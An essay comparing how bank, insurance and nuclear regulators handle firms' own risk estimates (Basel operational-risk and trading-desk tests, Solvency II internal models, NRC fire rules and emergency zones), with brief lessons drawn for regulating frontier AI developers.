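Operational risk covers losses from fraud, legal penalties, failed computer systems and other breakdowns in how a bank runs. Basel II let banks that had permission use their own models to calculate capital for these losses, aiming at the same 99.9% level as for loans. A bank combined its own loss records with other banks' losses and its staff's estimates of what could go wrong. It had much more freedom than with loans because the Committee prescribed no formula.

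The 2017 reforms abolished these models. The Committee explained that capital for operational risk had proved too low to cover some banks' losses, and that these losses were hard to model because they came from misconduct and inadequate systems and controls.

Large operational losses are hard to estimate partly because there is little data on them. A bank with 10,000 company loans and a yearly default probability of 1% has about 100 defaults a year, so it soon learns whether its estimate is badly wrong. An operational loss large enough to bankrupt it might happen once in several decades, if ever. After ten years without one, the bank can say with 95% confidence only that the yearly probability is below about 26%. To show with the same confidence that the probability is below one in a thousand, it would need almost 3,000 years without such a loss. Data on other banks' losses helps only to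 the extent that those banks have similar businesses and controls.

The bank also has to estimate how large the rare loss would be. It can fit a curve to its many small losses and extend it, but two curves that fit the small losses equally well can imply very different large losses. METR had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, when the estimate depended on a part of the curve with hardly any data.

Operational risk is the banking risk most like those of frontier AI. An AI developer has almost no record of catastrophic harm to learn from, and the harm it fears depends on people who adapt to its safeguards. The developer also replaces its models every few months, and one model's clean record is weak evidence that the next will be safe. If banks with decades of records could not produce estimates that supervisors trusted, a new AI developer is unlikely to produce them for its worst risks.

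The Committee replaced the models with a formula that starts from the size of a bank's business, measured mainly by several kinds of income averaged over three years. The charge is 12% of the first €1 billion of this indicator, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of anything above €30 billion. A bank with an indicator of €2 billion starts with a charge of €270 million (€120 million plus €150 million).

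A multiplier then adjusts the charge for the bank's losses over the past ten years. If this bank lost an average of €18 million a year, the multiplier is 1 and the charge stays at €270 million. If it lost twice as much, the charge would rise by only 24%, to about €335 million. Even with no losses, the charge would still be about €146 million. A&O Shearman notes that national regulators may leave past losses out of the calculation, but banks must still disclose them.

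The formula is not designed to measure the risk at a particular bank. Where the regulator excludes past losses from the formula, a bank with careless controls must hold as much capital as a careful bank of the same size, and improving its controls would not reduce that amount. The Committee accepted this because nobody could check the alternative number.

The Committee could set its percentages using losses from many banks over many years, while an AI regulator would have to set safeguards without any comparable record. The banking example is good evidence that a regulator may reasonably stop relying on firms' own models, but weaker evidence that an AI regulator would choose the right numbers to replace them.

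### What fixed weights miss

Defenders of internal models also have a good argument, because the standardised approach gives all unrated companies the same weight, whether their default probability is 0.05% or 10%. In the Committee's table, the formula gives those two companies weights of 19.65% and 193.09%. Neisen (2018), in *Basel IV*, notes that critics of the standardised approach objected to this insensitivity to risk, especially during the financial crisis, and to its use of agency ratings.

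Comparing two borrowers shows how that affects lending. The safe firm has a 0.25% chance of default and pays interest 1 percentage point above the bank's cost of funds. The risky firm has a 5% chance of default and pays 4 points above. (The interest margins are invented.) If either firm defaults, the bank loses 45% of the loan.

| | Safe firm | Risky firm |
|---|---|---|
| Margin less expected loss, per 100 lent | 0.89 | 1.75 |
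| Capital, fixed weight | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Return on that capital | 11% | 22% |
| Capital, own ratings | 3.96 | 11.99 |
| Return on that capital | 22% | 15% |

The bank does better by lending to the risky firm under the fixed weight, but to the safe firm under accurate ratings. If many banks respond to the fixed weight this way, the average loan in the class becomes riskier than the regulator assumed, and a weight that was once cautious may become too low. An AI schedule based on training compute could go wrong similarly if developers on the same line of the schedule had to use the same safeguards, whatever they trained their models to do.

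The German evidence weakens this argument without refuting it. The banks evidently had useful information, since their models ranked borrowers well and their interest rates reflected risk, but they had a reason not to pass all of it on to the regulator. After the reform, they did increase lending most to firms they rated as safe. But they also understated risk most for those firms, so some of the lending went to borrowers who were less safe than they looked.

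A regulator can make fixed weights more sensitive to risk by basing them on facts it can check, without asking banks for an estimate. For a mortgage, one such fact is the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. A mortgage is safer when the borrower owes 50% of the value than when they owe 95%, because selling the house is more likely to cover the debt. A valuer can be wrong or biased, but the regulator can at least get a second valuation.

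### The American proposal of 2026

The largest American banks calculate their risk-weighted assets twice, once with fixed weights and once with internal models, and the stricter result applies. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators proposed replacing this with a single calculation that uses no internal models for credit or operational risk. Banks could still use models for some trading risks. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, a legal commentary, reports that the standard formula for operational risk is meant to avoid the uncertainty and volatility of models.

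The regulators also wanted the fixed weights to distinguish better between loans. ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026) reports that a companion proposal for most other banks would make a mortgage's weight depend on the size of the loan relative to the property's value. That proposal, the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2026), would also lower the weight for company loans from 100% to 95%.

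The package that would drop the models would also lower capital requirements overall. Federal Reserve staff estimate that requirements for the highest-quality capital would fall by 4.8% at the largest banks, 5.2% at large regional banks and 7.8% at smaller ones, according to ABA Banking Journal. These estimates cover the whole package, which also changes a surcharge on the most interconnected banks.

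An earlier plan from 2023 would also have replaced internal models for these risks with standard formulas, but it would have raised capital requirements by as much as 20% at some banks. The Reuters article *US regulators soften bank capital rules, freeing billions for lending and buybacks* (Schroeder, 2026) describes how banks campaigned against the plan, winning over many lawmakers and dividing the regulators. Firms that lose discretion over the risk estimate can therefore still lobby over the weights.

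Michael Barr, who had led the 2023 effort, was the only one of the Federal Reserve's seven board members to vote against the new proposals. He called the changes "unnecessary and unwise" and estimated that the eight most interconnected banks would need around $60 billion less capital. Michelle Bowman, his successor as head of supervision, argued that requirements would match risks better and that capital would remain robust. Supporters also worry that high requirements push lending to firms outside bank regulation, where supervisors have less control over it.

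The proposals were not yet law at the start of December 2026. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, had sued, accusing Bowman of meeting secretly with the heads of large banks to manipulate the rules. The Federal Reserve asked the court to dismiss the case as premature because the rules were still pending (Perera, 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*). Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected the board to vote on the final rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

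## Trading desks and insurers: tests for using an internal model

A bank's poor estimate of the risk on its loans can go unnoticed for years. For trading, the Basel Committee added numerical tests that a bank must keep passing to use its own estimates. The tests apply separately to each trading desk, a group of traders who trade similar assets, such as corporate bonds or currencies. If one desk fails, the bank must calculate that desk's capital with the standardised approach, while its other desks stay on the internal model. The BIS text requires banks to update the results every quarter.

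### Backtesting

Every day, the bank's risk model forecasts how much the desk could lose over one day. At the 99% level, this forecast, called value-at-risk, is a loss the desk should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Backtesting compares the forecasts with what happened, and a day when the loss was larger than the forecast is an exception. In a year of 250 trading days, an accurate model should have two or three exceptions at the 99% level and about six at the 97.5% level.

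Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a trading desk can no longer use its internal model if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, in the past 12 months. The bank counts exceptions twice, once using the desk's actual profit or loss and once using what the desk would have made or lost if it had kept the previous evening's positions all day. The higher count applies, so traders can't hide a bad forecast by selling quickly when prices start to fall. A day for which the bank can't produce a forecast or a result also counts as an exception, so the bank gains nothing by failing to calculate one.

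The limits for desks are generous. Suppose a desk's losses exceed its 99% forecast on 3% of days, three times as often as they should. If days are independent, the desk would still have 12 or fewer exceptions in about 96% of years.

The Committee also tests the bank's model as a whole, at the 99% level only, and this test is much stricter. The bank multiplies its average modelled requirement by a number that depends on the count:

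| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | No increase |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92, rising with each exception | A higher requirement |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | A higher requirement, or loss of the model |

A bank whose model was wrong by the same factor of three would leave the green zone in about 87% of years. The test is strict enough that a bank with a perfectly accurate model would also leave it in about 11% of years, through bad luck, which is a good reason to make the consequences gradual. Five exceptions raise the multiplier by 13%, and the Committee doesn't treat the result as almost certain proof of a problem until there are ten.

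### The profit-and-loss attribution test

A desk can have few exceptions and still have a poor risk model. The model might leave out something that affects the desk's positions but happened not to move much that year. The Committee therefore added a test that doesn't depend on large losses.

Banks usually value a desk's positions with a detailed pricing model, which produces the profits they report, and forecast its losses with a simpler risk model. In the attribution test, the bank uses both models to calculate how much money the desk made or lost on the same positions each day for 250 days. It then compares the two lists of results in two ways.

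One measure, the Spearman correlation, shows how closely the two models agree on the order of the days from worst to best. It is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The other, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, shows how closely the sizes of the models' results match overall. For each amount, the bank calculates the share of days on which each model's result was at or below it, and the statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. If the pricing model shows losses of at least $1 million on 40 of 250 days and the risk model shows them on only 15, the difference at that amount is 25/250, or 0.10.

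| Colour | Correlation | Largest difference | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Above 0.80 | and below 0.09 | The desk uses the internal model |
| Amber | Any result that is neither green nor red | | The desk uses the internal model, and the bank pays a capital surcharge |
| Red | Below 0.70 | or above 0.12 | The desk uses the standardised approach |

Both measures are necessary. A risk model that reported exactly half of every gain and loss would rank the days perfectly, giving a correlation of 1. But if the daily results followed a bell curve, the largest difference would be about 0.16, and the desk would be rated red.

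A bank may remove some harmless differences between the two calculations, such as those that arise when its risk department collects prices at a different time of day. It must document the change, justify it to the supervisor, and show how it affects the result. It may never change the pricing model's data to match the risk model, which would be an easy way to pass the test.

### Risk factors with too few prices

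Even on a desk that passes both tests, the bank can't use its main model for every risk. The model is built from risk factors, which are the market rates and prices that affect the value of the desk's positions. Some, such as the dollar-euro exchange rate, can be seen in trades all day. Others, such as the extra interest investors demand from one small company, may be visible only when somebody trades its bonds.

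For a risk factor to count as modellable, the Basel Committee requires one of the following:

- at least 24 real price observations in a year, with no 90-day period that has fewer than four; or
- at least 100 real price observations in the past 12 months.

The bank can count only one observation a day. A price is real if the bank traded at it, if two independent parties traded at it, or if somebody quoted it and was committed to trade. The bank's own valuation doesn't count. If a company's bonds traded on 30 days last year, but only two of those days were after June, the factor fails. But if they traded on 100 days in the first half of the year and not at all in the second, the factor passes, because the second option has no rule about gaps.

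A bank can collect enough prices more easily by defining its factors broadly, for instance by treating bonds that mature in two years and in three years as the same. But a model with broad factors follows the desk's profits less closely, which makes the attribution test harder to pass. The Committee notes this trade-off and leaves the choice to the bank.

When a factor fails the test because the bank has too few prices for it, the desk keeps its model for the other factors and the bank adds a separate charge for this one. The Basel Committee bases the charge on a stress scenario, in which the price changes severely over at least 20 days. The scenario must be at least as cautious as the main model's calculation. If the bank can't offer a scenario that its supervisor accepts, it must use the maximum possible loss, which for a bond it owns would normally be the bond's entire value.

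For some products the data don't matter. Banks must always use the standardised approach for securitisations, which are investments backed by pools of loans.

### One desk through a failed test

Suppose a bond desk needs €18 million of capital under the internal model and €30 million under the standardised approach (the figures are invented). In April it begins trading bonds that the issuer can repay early. The pricing model accounts for possible early repayment, but the risk model doesn't until the bank corrects it in October. The desk stays within the limit at the 97.5% level throughout.

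| Quarter ending | Exceptions at 99% in past year | Correlation | Largest difference | Method | Capital (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 5 | 0.86 | 0.07 | Internal model | 18 |
| June | 8 | 0.77 | 0.10 | Internal model with surcharge | 24 |
| September | 14 | 0.66 | 0.13 | Standardised | 30 |
| December | 15 | 0.74 | 0.11 | Standardised | 30 |
| March | 13 | 0.81 | 0.08 | Standardised | 30 |
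| June | 10 | 0.87 | 0.07 | Internal model | 18 |

In the first June the desk is rated amber, so the bank faces a capital surcharge. The surcharge is a fraction, at most half, of the amount by which the standardised requirement exceeds the modelled one. Here it is €6 million if the bank's other modelled desks save capital in the same proportion. In September the desk fails both tests, and either failure alone would have disqualified it from using the internal model.

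A desk must meet a stricter standard to regain its model than to keep it. Its attribution results must be green, and it must have stayed within the exception limits over the past 12 months. In December the desk fails both conditions. Its results are amber again, which was good enough to keep the model in June, and it has 15 exceptions. The following March it is green but still has 13 exceptions, one too many. It regains the model in June, when four exceptions from the previous spring have dropped out of the count.

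Nobody had to estimate how risky the new bonds were to raise the requirement, and the supervisor didn't have to prove that the model was wrong, which takes time and invites argument. The Committee allows exceptions in a severe market crisis, when accurate models at many banks might fail the tests at the same time. Supervisors may then let desks keep their models while the banks update them. Otherwise, the rules could raise capital requirements across the whole market just as banks were losing money.

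A failed test costs the bank money only if the standardised approach is stricter. If the standardised approach gave this desk €15 million, the bank would save €3 million by failing. A bank can also choose which desks to put forward for the internal model, and it has a reason to leave out those for which the standardised approach is cheaper.

### Why a bank might give up its model

Under these rules, an internal model takes a lot of work to run. The bank needs a daily forecast and several versions of the daily profit for every desk, and evidence of real prices for thousands of factors. According to a question that the Basel Committee answered, a single part of the requirement can involve up to 63 calculations a day, although the Committee lets banks do some of them weekly. At least 10% of the bank's market-risk requirement must also come from desks that pass, or the bank loses permission to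 use the model for any desk.

The possible saving is limited too. The Committee doesn't fully accept a bank's claim that losses in different markets will offset each other. If the model gives €10 million for interest rates, €10 million for shares and €14 million for both together, the bank must use €17 million, halfway between the combined figure and the simple sum. The bank also faces charges for factors with few prices, and the output floor limits the total reduction. A bank with a small trading business could reasonably decide that the formula is cheaper after counting the cost of staff and computers.

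Countries have been slow to adopt these rules. In March 2020, the Basel Committee postponed the start from January 2022 to January 2023. In 2025, the European Union postponed its version to January 2027. The United Kingdom's bank supervisor, the PRA, has chosen to give permission desk by desk, as the Committee intended. In 2025, it planned to start the internal-model part in January 2028, a year after its other new capital rules. The American proposal, which would keep models for some trading risks, is still pending.

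### What insurers may estimate for themselves

European insurers have a wider choice of methods but no comparable daily tests. Under Solvency II, the EU's rules for insurers, a company must hold enough capital to survive a loss expected only once in 200 years. The requirement covers losses over a single year from investments, borrowers who default and insurance claims, among other things (Grochola and Schluetter, 2023). The company can calculate the amount with a standard formula set by the regulator, or replace some or all of the formula with its own model.

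The smallest change is to keep the regulator's formula but replace some of its numbers. With its supervisor's permission, an insurer can use numbers from its own records, such as how much its claims vary from year to year. Longer records get more weight. Five years of data get a weight of 34%, and full weight takes 10 or 15 years, depending on the type of insurance. In an invented example where the standard figure for variation is 10% and the insurer's own data suggest 6%, five years of data would lower the figure only to about 8.6%. The fixed number is replaced gradually as the insurer's evidence improves, so the insurer doesn't have to pass a single test.

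An insurer with a partial internal model estimates some kinds of risk itself, such as storm damage, and uses the standard formula for the rest. A full internal model covers all of its risks. A supervisor must approve either kind of model, according to EIOPA (2025), the EU's authority for insurance and pensions.

Most insurers don't use an internal model. Milliman (2024), a consultancy, examined 795 companies in the EU, the United Kingdom and Gibraltar that mainly sell insurance other than life insurance. At the end of 2023, 88% of them used the fixed standard formula, and they accounted for 55% of the total capital requirement. The other 12%, about 95 companies, used their own models and accounted for 45%, so their average requirement was about six times as large. That is what one would expect if building a model costs a small insurer about as much as a large one.

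EIOPA's *Non-life underwriting risk comparative study in internal models* (2024) compared insurers' internal models with the standard formula for two risks: that future claims will exceed premiums, and that old claims will cost more than the insurer has set aside. For most types of insurance, companies with internal models held less capital relative to the size of their business than the formula would require. In a number of cases, the results also varied widely between companies.

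This might mean that insurers underestimate their risks when it saves them capital, as German banks did. But an insurer with unusually safe business also has the most to gain from building a model, so honest insurers would produce the same pattern. The German study could tell these explanations apart because it compared two banks' estimates for the same firm, but a comparison of insurers with different customers can't.

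An EU insurer without an approved model of credit risk may assess a borrower itself, but its assessment should not lead to a lower capital requirement than an outside rating would, so that the insurer doesn't benefit from its own optimism.

### Capital add-ons

If an insurer's calculation doesn't fit its business, the supervisor can require extra capital, called an add-on. EIOPA lists the legal grounds: the insurer's risks differ significantly from what the standard formula or its own model assumes, its management falls well short of the required standards, or certain permitted adjustments to its accounts make the calculation's result misleading.

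An add-on can therefore account for a company's unusual risks that the formula misses, but supervisors seldom use one. EIOPA (2018) reported that six national supervisors had set add-ons for 23 insurers in 2017, and called this use "extremely limited". Eighteen of the add-ons were already in place in 2016. In 2020, seven supervisors set add-ons, and EIOPA (2021) found fewer add-ons in total than in 2019.

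The low numbers could mean that the formula suits nearly every insurer. EIOPA suggested another possible reason, that add-ons have a negative image. To impose one, a supervisor has to single out a company and defend the decision, whereas a bank whose desk has 13 exceptions has to change methods without anyone accusing it of wrongdoing.

### Forecasts that daily results can check

A trading desk makes about 250 forecasts a year and learns within a day whether each one was good enough. The tests depend on this frequent feedback, so they work best for forecasts of ordinary days, which matter least. The capital requirement is based instead on the average loss in the worst 2.5% of outcomes during a year of severe market stress. A bank can show that its model works from day to day, but it has to assume that the model will also work in a crisis.

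Banks lack even the daily check for the risk that a company whose bonds or shares the desk holds will default. The Basel Committee requires a separate model for this risk, which must estimate a loss that the bank would exceed in only one year in a thousand. The Committee accepts that ordinary backtesting of such a model is impossible. It permits the model anyway, but relies on stress tests that go beyond past events, and doesn't let a bank assume a yearly default probability below 0.03%. This is hard to reconcile with the Committee's decision to abolish operational-risk models, which had the same problem. Its best defence is probably that banks have long records of defaults and market prices to work from, even if they can't check the final figure.

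An insurer with an accurate model has about a 90% chance of going 20 years without a loss above the model's 1-in-200-year estimate. If such a loss is really four times as likely, the chance is still about 67%, so 20 years without one is weak evidence that the model is accurate. Supervisors must instead judge the model's assumptions and compare the model with those of other companies. EIOPA's *What are internal models?* describes this comparison as the purpose of three regular studies. A frontier AI developer has no daily outcomes for checking an estimate of catastrophic harm, so a regulator couldn't copy the pass marks for trading desks. It could, however, copy the rule that a missing number counts against the firm.

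## Nuclear plants: fixed rules and plant-specific risk analysis

Serious accidents are so rare that a reactor's owner gets even less feedback on a risk estimate than an insurer does. American regulators licensed reactors for well over a decade before anyone had seriously estimated the chance of such an accident, so they needed rules that did not depend on an estimate.

### Licensing without probabilities

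The regulators drew up a list of accidents, called design-basis accidents, that every plant had to withstand. The best known is a sudden, complete break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water to the reactor. The applicant had to show by calculation that the emergency systems would keep the fuel from overheating after such a break, but didn't have to show how often one would happen.

The applicant also had to show that each safety function would still work if any one component failed at the same time. Under this single-failure rule, if one pump can cool the core after a pipe break, the plant needs at least two, with separate power supplies and controls.

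Wide margins allowed for errors in the calculation itself. For example, a method that US regulators adopted in 1974 required applicants to assume that the fuel would give off 20% more heat after shutdown than the standard estimate.

An engineer can check most of this with drawings and experiments, but whether a design meets the single-failure rule doesn't depend on how reliable its components are. Two pumps that each fail once in ten attempts satisfy the rule, and both will fail about once in 100 attempts. If each fails once in 1,000 attempts, the pair still only satisfies the same rule, but both will fail about once in a million. These figures assume that the pumps fail independently, which they won't if one fire can burn through the cables to both.

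### Estimating the chance of a meltdown

The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen, estimated these chances for two American reactors. Its method became known as probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA. The analyst starts with an event such as a broken pipe and traces each way the plant could respond, depending on which systems work. For each system, the analyst identifies the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that would disable it.

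Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and each of two emergency pumps fails once in 100 attempts. If the pumps fail independently, the yearly chance of a break that neither pump can deal with is

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million.

If a shared fault also disables both pumps once in 1,000 attempts, that adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million. The total is eleven times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared fault. An analyst who overlooked that fault would badly understate the risk, even after measuring the pumps carefully.

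A full probabilistic risk assessment has three levels (NRC and EPRI, *PRA Fundamentals and Overview*, 2011). The first estimates how often the reactor core would be damaged, the second how much radioactive material would escape, and the third how many people would be harmed. Many regulatory decisions use only the first level.

The *Reactor Safety Study* put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It also found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the giant pipe break that licensing had mainly focused on. In 1978 a review group praised the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its numbers, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. That March, a stuck valve and a series of operators' mistakes caused a partial meltdown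 at Three Mile Island. The study had therefore been more reliable in identifying the main sources of risk than in estimating the size of the risk, much as banks' models were better at ranking borrowers than at estimating how many would default.

### Browns Ferry and the 20-foot rule

In March 1975, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to electrical cables. *Oversight and Status of Implementing a Risk-Informed Approach to Fire Safety* (2012), by Congress's auditors at GAO, recounts that the fire burned for seven hours, impaired the cooling systems and left operators unable to monitor the reactor normally. According to *Fire When NOT Ready* (2014), by Lochbaum, who was then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the NRC, workers prevented two meltdowns through manual emergency action.

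The NRC responded with a fixed rule, Appendix R, which took effect in 1981. It applies to older plants, and newer ones have similar conditions in their licences. At least one set of the equipment needed to shut the reactor down must survive a fire. Where two sets share an area, the plant must separate them in one of three ways:

- a barrier that resists fire for three hours;
- more than 20 feet of horizontal space with nothing combustible in it, plus fire detectors and automatic suppression, such as sprinklers; or
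- a barrier that resists fire for one hour, plus detectors and automatic suppression.

A plant that can't do any of these must have another way to shut down the reactor. The rule doesn't depend on how likely a fire is. Lochbaum explains that the plant's owner had to assume a fire would destroy everything in its zone, usually a whole room, and show that enough equipment outside would survive.

An inspector can check the 20-foot separation with a tape measure, but that doesn't show that 20 feet is the right distance. The NRC published *Investigation of twenty-foot separation distance as a fire protection method* (Cline, Von Riesemann and Chavez, 1983) three years after adopting the figure.

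### More than 900 exceptions

The country's 104 reactors had 80 different designs, and many had been built before the rule existed. By April 2012, the NRC had granted more than 900 exemptions and similar deviations. NRC officials told GAO about one plant that had 17½ feet between two safety systems instead of the required 20. The plant took eight months to get an exemption, although the officials thought the safety issue was minor or nonexistent. They estimated that a single exemption could cost a plant tens of thousands of dollars.

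In the late 1990s the NRC examined 169 exemptions at 13 reactors and found only five that might matter much to risk. The agency couldn't extend this finding to the other 90 reactors, but the finding suggests that most of the paperwork concerned harmless departures from the rule. However, identifying the five that might not be harmless required a risk analysis.

Enforcement was also weak. In 1986 NRC staff complained that some owners had barely begun the required changes and were asking for extensions to 1990 or beyond. Lochbaum writes that inspectors in the late 1990s found that many reactors didn't comply. Without the NRC's approval, their owners were relying on workers to run to pumps and valves and operate them by hand if the cables burned. When the NRC proposed approving such actions, NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, objected in 2005 that the agency was doing so because it had failed to enforce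 the rule.

### A second way to comply

Since 2004, a plant has been able to comply instead with NFPA 805, a National Fire Protection Association standard. Its owner uses fire models to estimate how a fire would spread and how soon detectors, sprinklers or workers would stop it, and a PRA to estimate the chance that the fire would lead to core damage. Analysts from other companies review the PRA, and the NRC then decides whether to amend the plant's licence. Once the licence is amended, the owner can make small changes to the plant's fire protection without NRC approval if each adds less than 1 in 10 million to the yearly chance of core damage and meets a few other conditions.

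Some fixed rules still apply. Federal regulations (eCFR) forbid one type of reactor from relying solely on "feed-and-bleed" after a fire. Feed-and-bleed means pumping water into the reactor at high pressure and letting it out through relief valves. A plant can't use a favourable risk estimate to get around the ban.

The NRC didn't make the new standard compulsory, because its rules generally require it to show that a new requirement would substantially improve safety at a justifiable cost, and its staff weren't sure they could show this. According to NRC's *Overview of the Alternate Fire Protection Rule [10 CFR 50.48(c)]*, the owners of 51 reactors had said by March 2009 that they would switch, but several withdrew, and 43 of the 46 reactors that remained committed had received their licence amendments by May 2019.

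Switching cost far more than expected. At Shearon Harris in North Carolina, one of the two pilot plants, the expected cost rose from $40 million to nearly $80 million, including modifications. According to the plant's owner in NRC's *Briefing on Fire Protection Lessons Learned from Shearon Harris* (2009), the earlier model of accidents that begin with equipment failures had about 40 scenarios, and the new fire model had nearly 4,000. NRC officials told GAO that many owners didn't know exactly where their important cables ran and had to trace them before they could begin the analysis. GAO interviewed the operators of six plants that had stayed with the fixed rule, and all six gave cost as a reason.

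### What the fire analyses found

At Shearon Harris, the analysis led to 45 modifications, including at least two that the plant did not need in order to meet the 20-foot rule. One was a backup water supply, with its own diesel generator, for the seals on the reactor's main cooling pumps. These seals can leak if they lose their cooling, so the backup also protects against accidents not caused by fire. Another was a set of detectors inside electrical cabinets, which can pick up particles from an overheating cable before there is any smoke or flame.

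The analyses also identified unnecessary work. Operators at one plant told GAO that their analysis showed no need for the manual actions the fixed rule had required in 70 areas, though the NRC had not yet reviewed that analysis. Assuming that a whole room burns is cautious about the equipment in the room, but it doesn't identify which cabinet is most likely to start the fire.

These findings came from people who had paid for the analysis or promoted it, so they call for some care. But an owner who wanted only to relax the rules would have had little reason to install the seal supply or the detectors.

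Some owners, however, thought the new analyses also misdirected effort. At an NRC briefing in June 2014, FENOC, a company that ran four reactors, complained that the analyses overstated the risk of fire compared with experience and were leading to unnecessary modifications. The disagreement is hard to settle because analysts know much less about how often a small fire becomes dangerous than about how often fires start. American plants reported 152 fires from 1995 to late 2011, but no fire since Browns Ferry has threatened a reactor's ability to shut down safely. Several operators and consultants told GAO that the NRC's guidance had filled this gap with excessively cautious assumptions. NRC officials agreed that parts of the guidance were cautious, but not excessively so.

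The accuracy of fire risk estimates affects where a plant owner should spend money. In 2008 an NRC official attributed about half of the risk of core damage at operating reactors to fire. If the fire estimates were three times too high, the true share would be a quarter, and some of the money spent on fire safety might do more good elsewhere. In slides published by NRC (2014), a risk analyst praised the better understanding of fire risk but asked whether the standard's other requirements had been worth the effort.

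### Risk measured against an imaginary plant

Gallucci was the NRC's expert on fire PRA during most of the changeover. In *Risk-Deformed Regulation*, Gallucci (2018) argues that the agency was wrong to rely mainly on how much riskier a plant would be than a hypothetical version of it that fully complied with the old rule. The agency could have set a limit on the plant's total fire risk instead.

Since the old rule allowed several kinds of separation, an owner could choose which imaginary plant to use. Suppose a plant's fire risk after the changeover is 6 in 100,000 a year, and the NRC will normally accept an increase of no more than 1 in 100,000. (The risk figures are invented, but the limit comes from NRC guidance.)

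| Imaginary compliant plant | Its fire risk per year | Apparent increase | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-hour barriers | 4 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | No |
| 20 feet of space, with detection and suppression | 5.5 in 100,000 | 0.5 in 100,000 | Yes |

The real plant is equally dangerous in both rows, so the owner can pass by choosing the riskier comparison. German banks could lower their capital requirements by reporting their borrowers as safer, but a plant owner can get a better result without changing any estimate of its own plant's risk.

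Gallucci also thinks the NRC let plants claim questionable reductions in risk for some measures. He still concludes that the plants that switched are at least as safe as before, but he objects that some may have missed chances to become safer by using measures that seemed to reduce risk in place of ones that would have reduced it.

The same calculations could count against an owner. In slides for the briefing where FENOC spoke, Lochbaum described Duke Energy's request to move the deadline for fire protection work at its Oconee plant from the end of 2012 to the end of 2014. Duke had already missed the original deadline. The NRC refused because the delay would raise the chance of core damage by four times the largest increase it could accept, even at a very safe plant. The estimate gave the NRC a good reason to refuse, but it couldn't speed up the work. Six months later, the NRC ordered Duke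 to finish by November 2016, almost two years after the date Duke had requested.

### The years between two rules

Lochbaum's strongest objection is to the changeover. The NRC suspended some penalties for plants preparing to switch, to encourage them to find and fix their own problems. In 2014, ten years after the new rule took effect, more than 40 reactors were still running without complying with either rule. The NRC relied on temporary measures such as workers patrolling for fires. Lochbaum argues that the safety gains the industry claimed for NFPA 805 were also a measure of the extra risk the public bore until the work was finished.

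A bank in this position stays on the standardised approach until its supervisor approves its model. Nuclear plants had a formal fallback too, since a plant that abandoned the switch had to meet the fixed rule or seek exemptions from it. But many plants had never fully complied with that rule, and enforcing it during the changeover would have meant rebuilding parts of those plants twice or shutting them down. A fallback is much more useful if the regulator makes firms comply with it before they start work on an alternative.

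### How far to plan for an evacuation

After Three Mile Island, the NRC required every large plant to have an emergency planning zone with a radius of about 10 miles, where local authorities prepare to evacuate people or tell them to stay indoors. The zone's exact shape follows roads and local boundaries. A second zone, with a radius of about 50 miles, is for protecting food and water.

A government task force chose the 10-mile radius in 1978, partly by using results from the *Reactor Safety Study* to see how far dangerous doses might reach. The radius is thus a fixed rule based partly on a probabilistic estimate. Individual plants don't have to repeat the analysis, but plants with smaller reactors than those in the study don't benefit from the difference.

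Developers of small reactors objected to the 10-mile zone. A reactor with a twentieth of the fuel can release far less radioactive material, but sirens, evacuation plans and regular exercises across the same 314 square miles would cost about as much as they do for a large reactor. The developers would have to recover that cost by selling much less electricity. Some of them want to build close to factories that need heat, or on the sites of old coal plants, where the zone might include a whole town.

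Under a 2023 NRC rule, operators of small reactors and newer designs can calculate the size of their emergency planning zone. The zone must cover the area where an accident could expose people to more than 1 rem over four days and where they would need prompt protection planned in advance. One rem is about three years' worth of natural background radiation. The calculation accounts for how likely different accidents are, how much material they would release, and the weather. If the zone fits inside the plant's fence, the NRC doesn't require dedicated evacuation plans for the surrounding area.

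Suppose a large reactor's release would cause a dose of 1 rem at 10 miles, and that the dose falls in proportion to distance raised to the power 1.5. (Real calculations are much more detailed.) A reactor that released a twentieth as much would reach 1 rem at

10 × (1/20)^(1/1.5) ≈ 1.4 miles.

If the developer had underestimated the release by a factor of five, the right distance would be about 4 miles. People living 3 miles away would then have no evacuation plan, because the developer had miscalculated the release from a reactor that might never have operated before.

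Opponents of the rule, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, point out that emergency planning is supposed to protect people when other safety measures fail, possibly in a way the designer didn't foresee. If the same analysis justifies both the reactor's design and the smaller zone, one error can weaken both. But 10 miles is excessive for a reactor that doesn't contain enough radioactive material to harm anyone a mile away, and a fixed rule could deal with this by setting different distances for different sizes of reactor.

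### Assuming the worst

The developer of a very small reactor may be able to avoid estimating probabilities altogether by using a bounding analysis, which means calculating the worst credible outcome and showing that even this would be tolerable.

NRC staff proposed a version for advanced reactors called the alternative evaluation for risk insights, or AERI. The developer would choose an accident at least as bad as any the plant could credibly have, and calculate the dose to someone standing 100 metres away. The staff's draft limited this dose to 1 rem over the first four days and set further limits for later years. A developer that met the limits would not need a full PRA, but would still have to search for weaknesses in its design and show that the plant had several independent layers of protection.

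If the worst accident at a tiny reactor would give a dose of 0.4 rem, the developer doesn't need to know whether it would happen once in 100 years or once in a million years, because the dose is under the limit either way. A reactor that released 100 times as much radioactive material under the same conditions would give a dose of 40 rem. Its developer would have to improve the design or show that the accident was very unlikely, and showing that would require an estimate of its probability.

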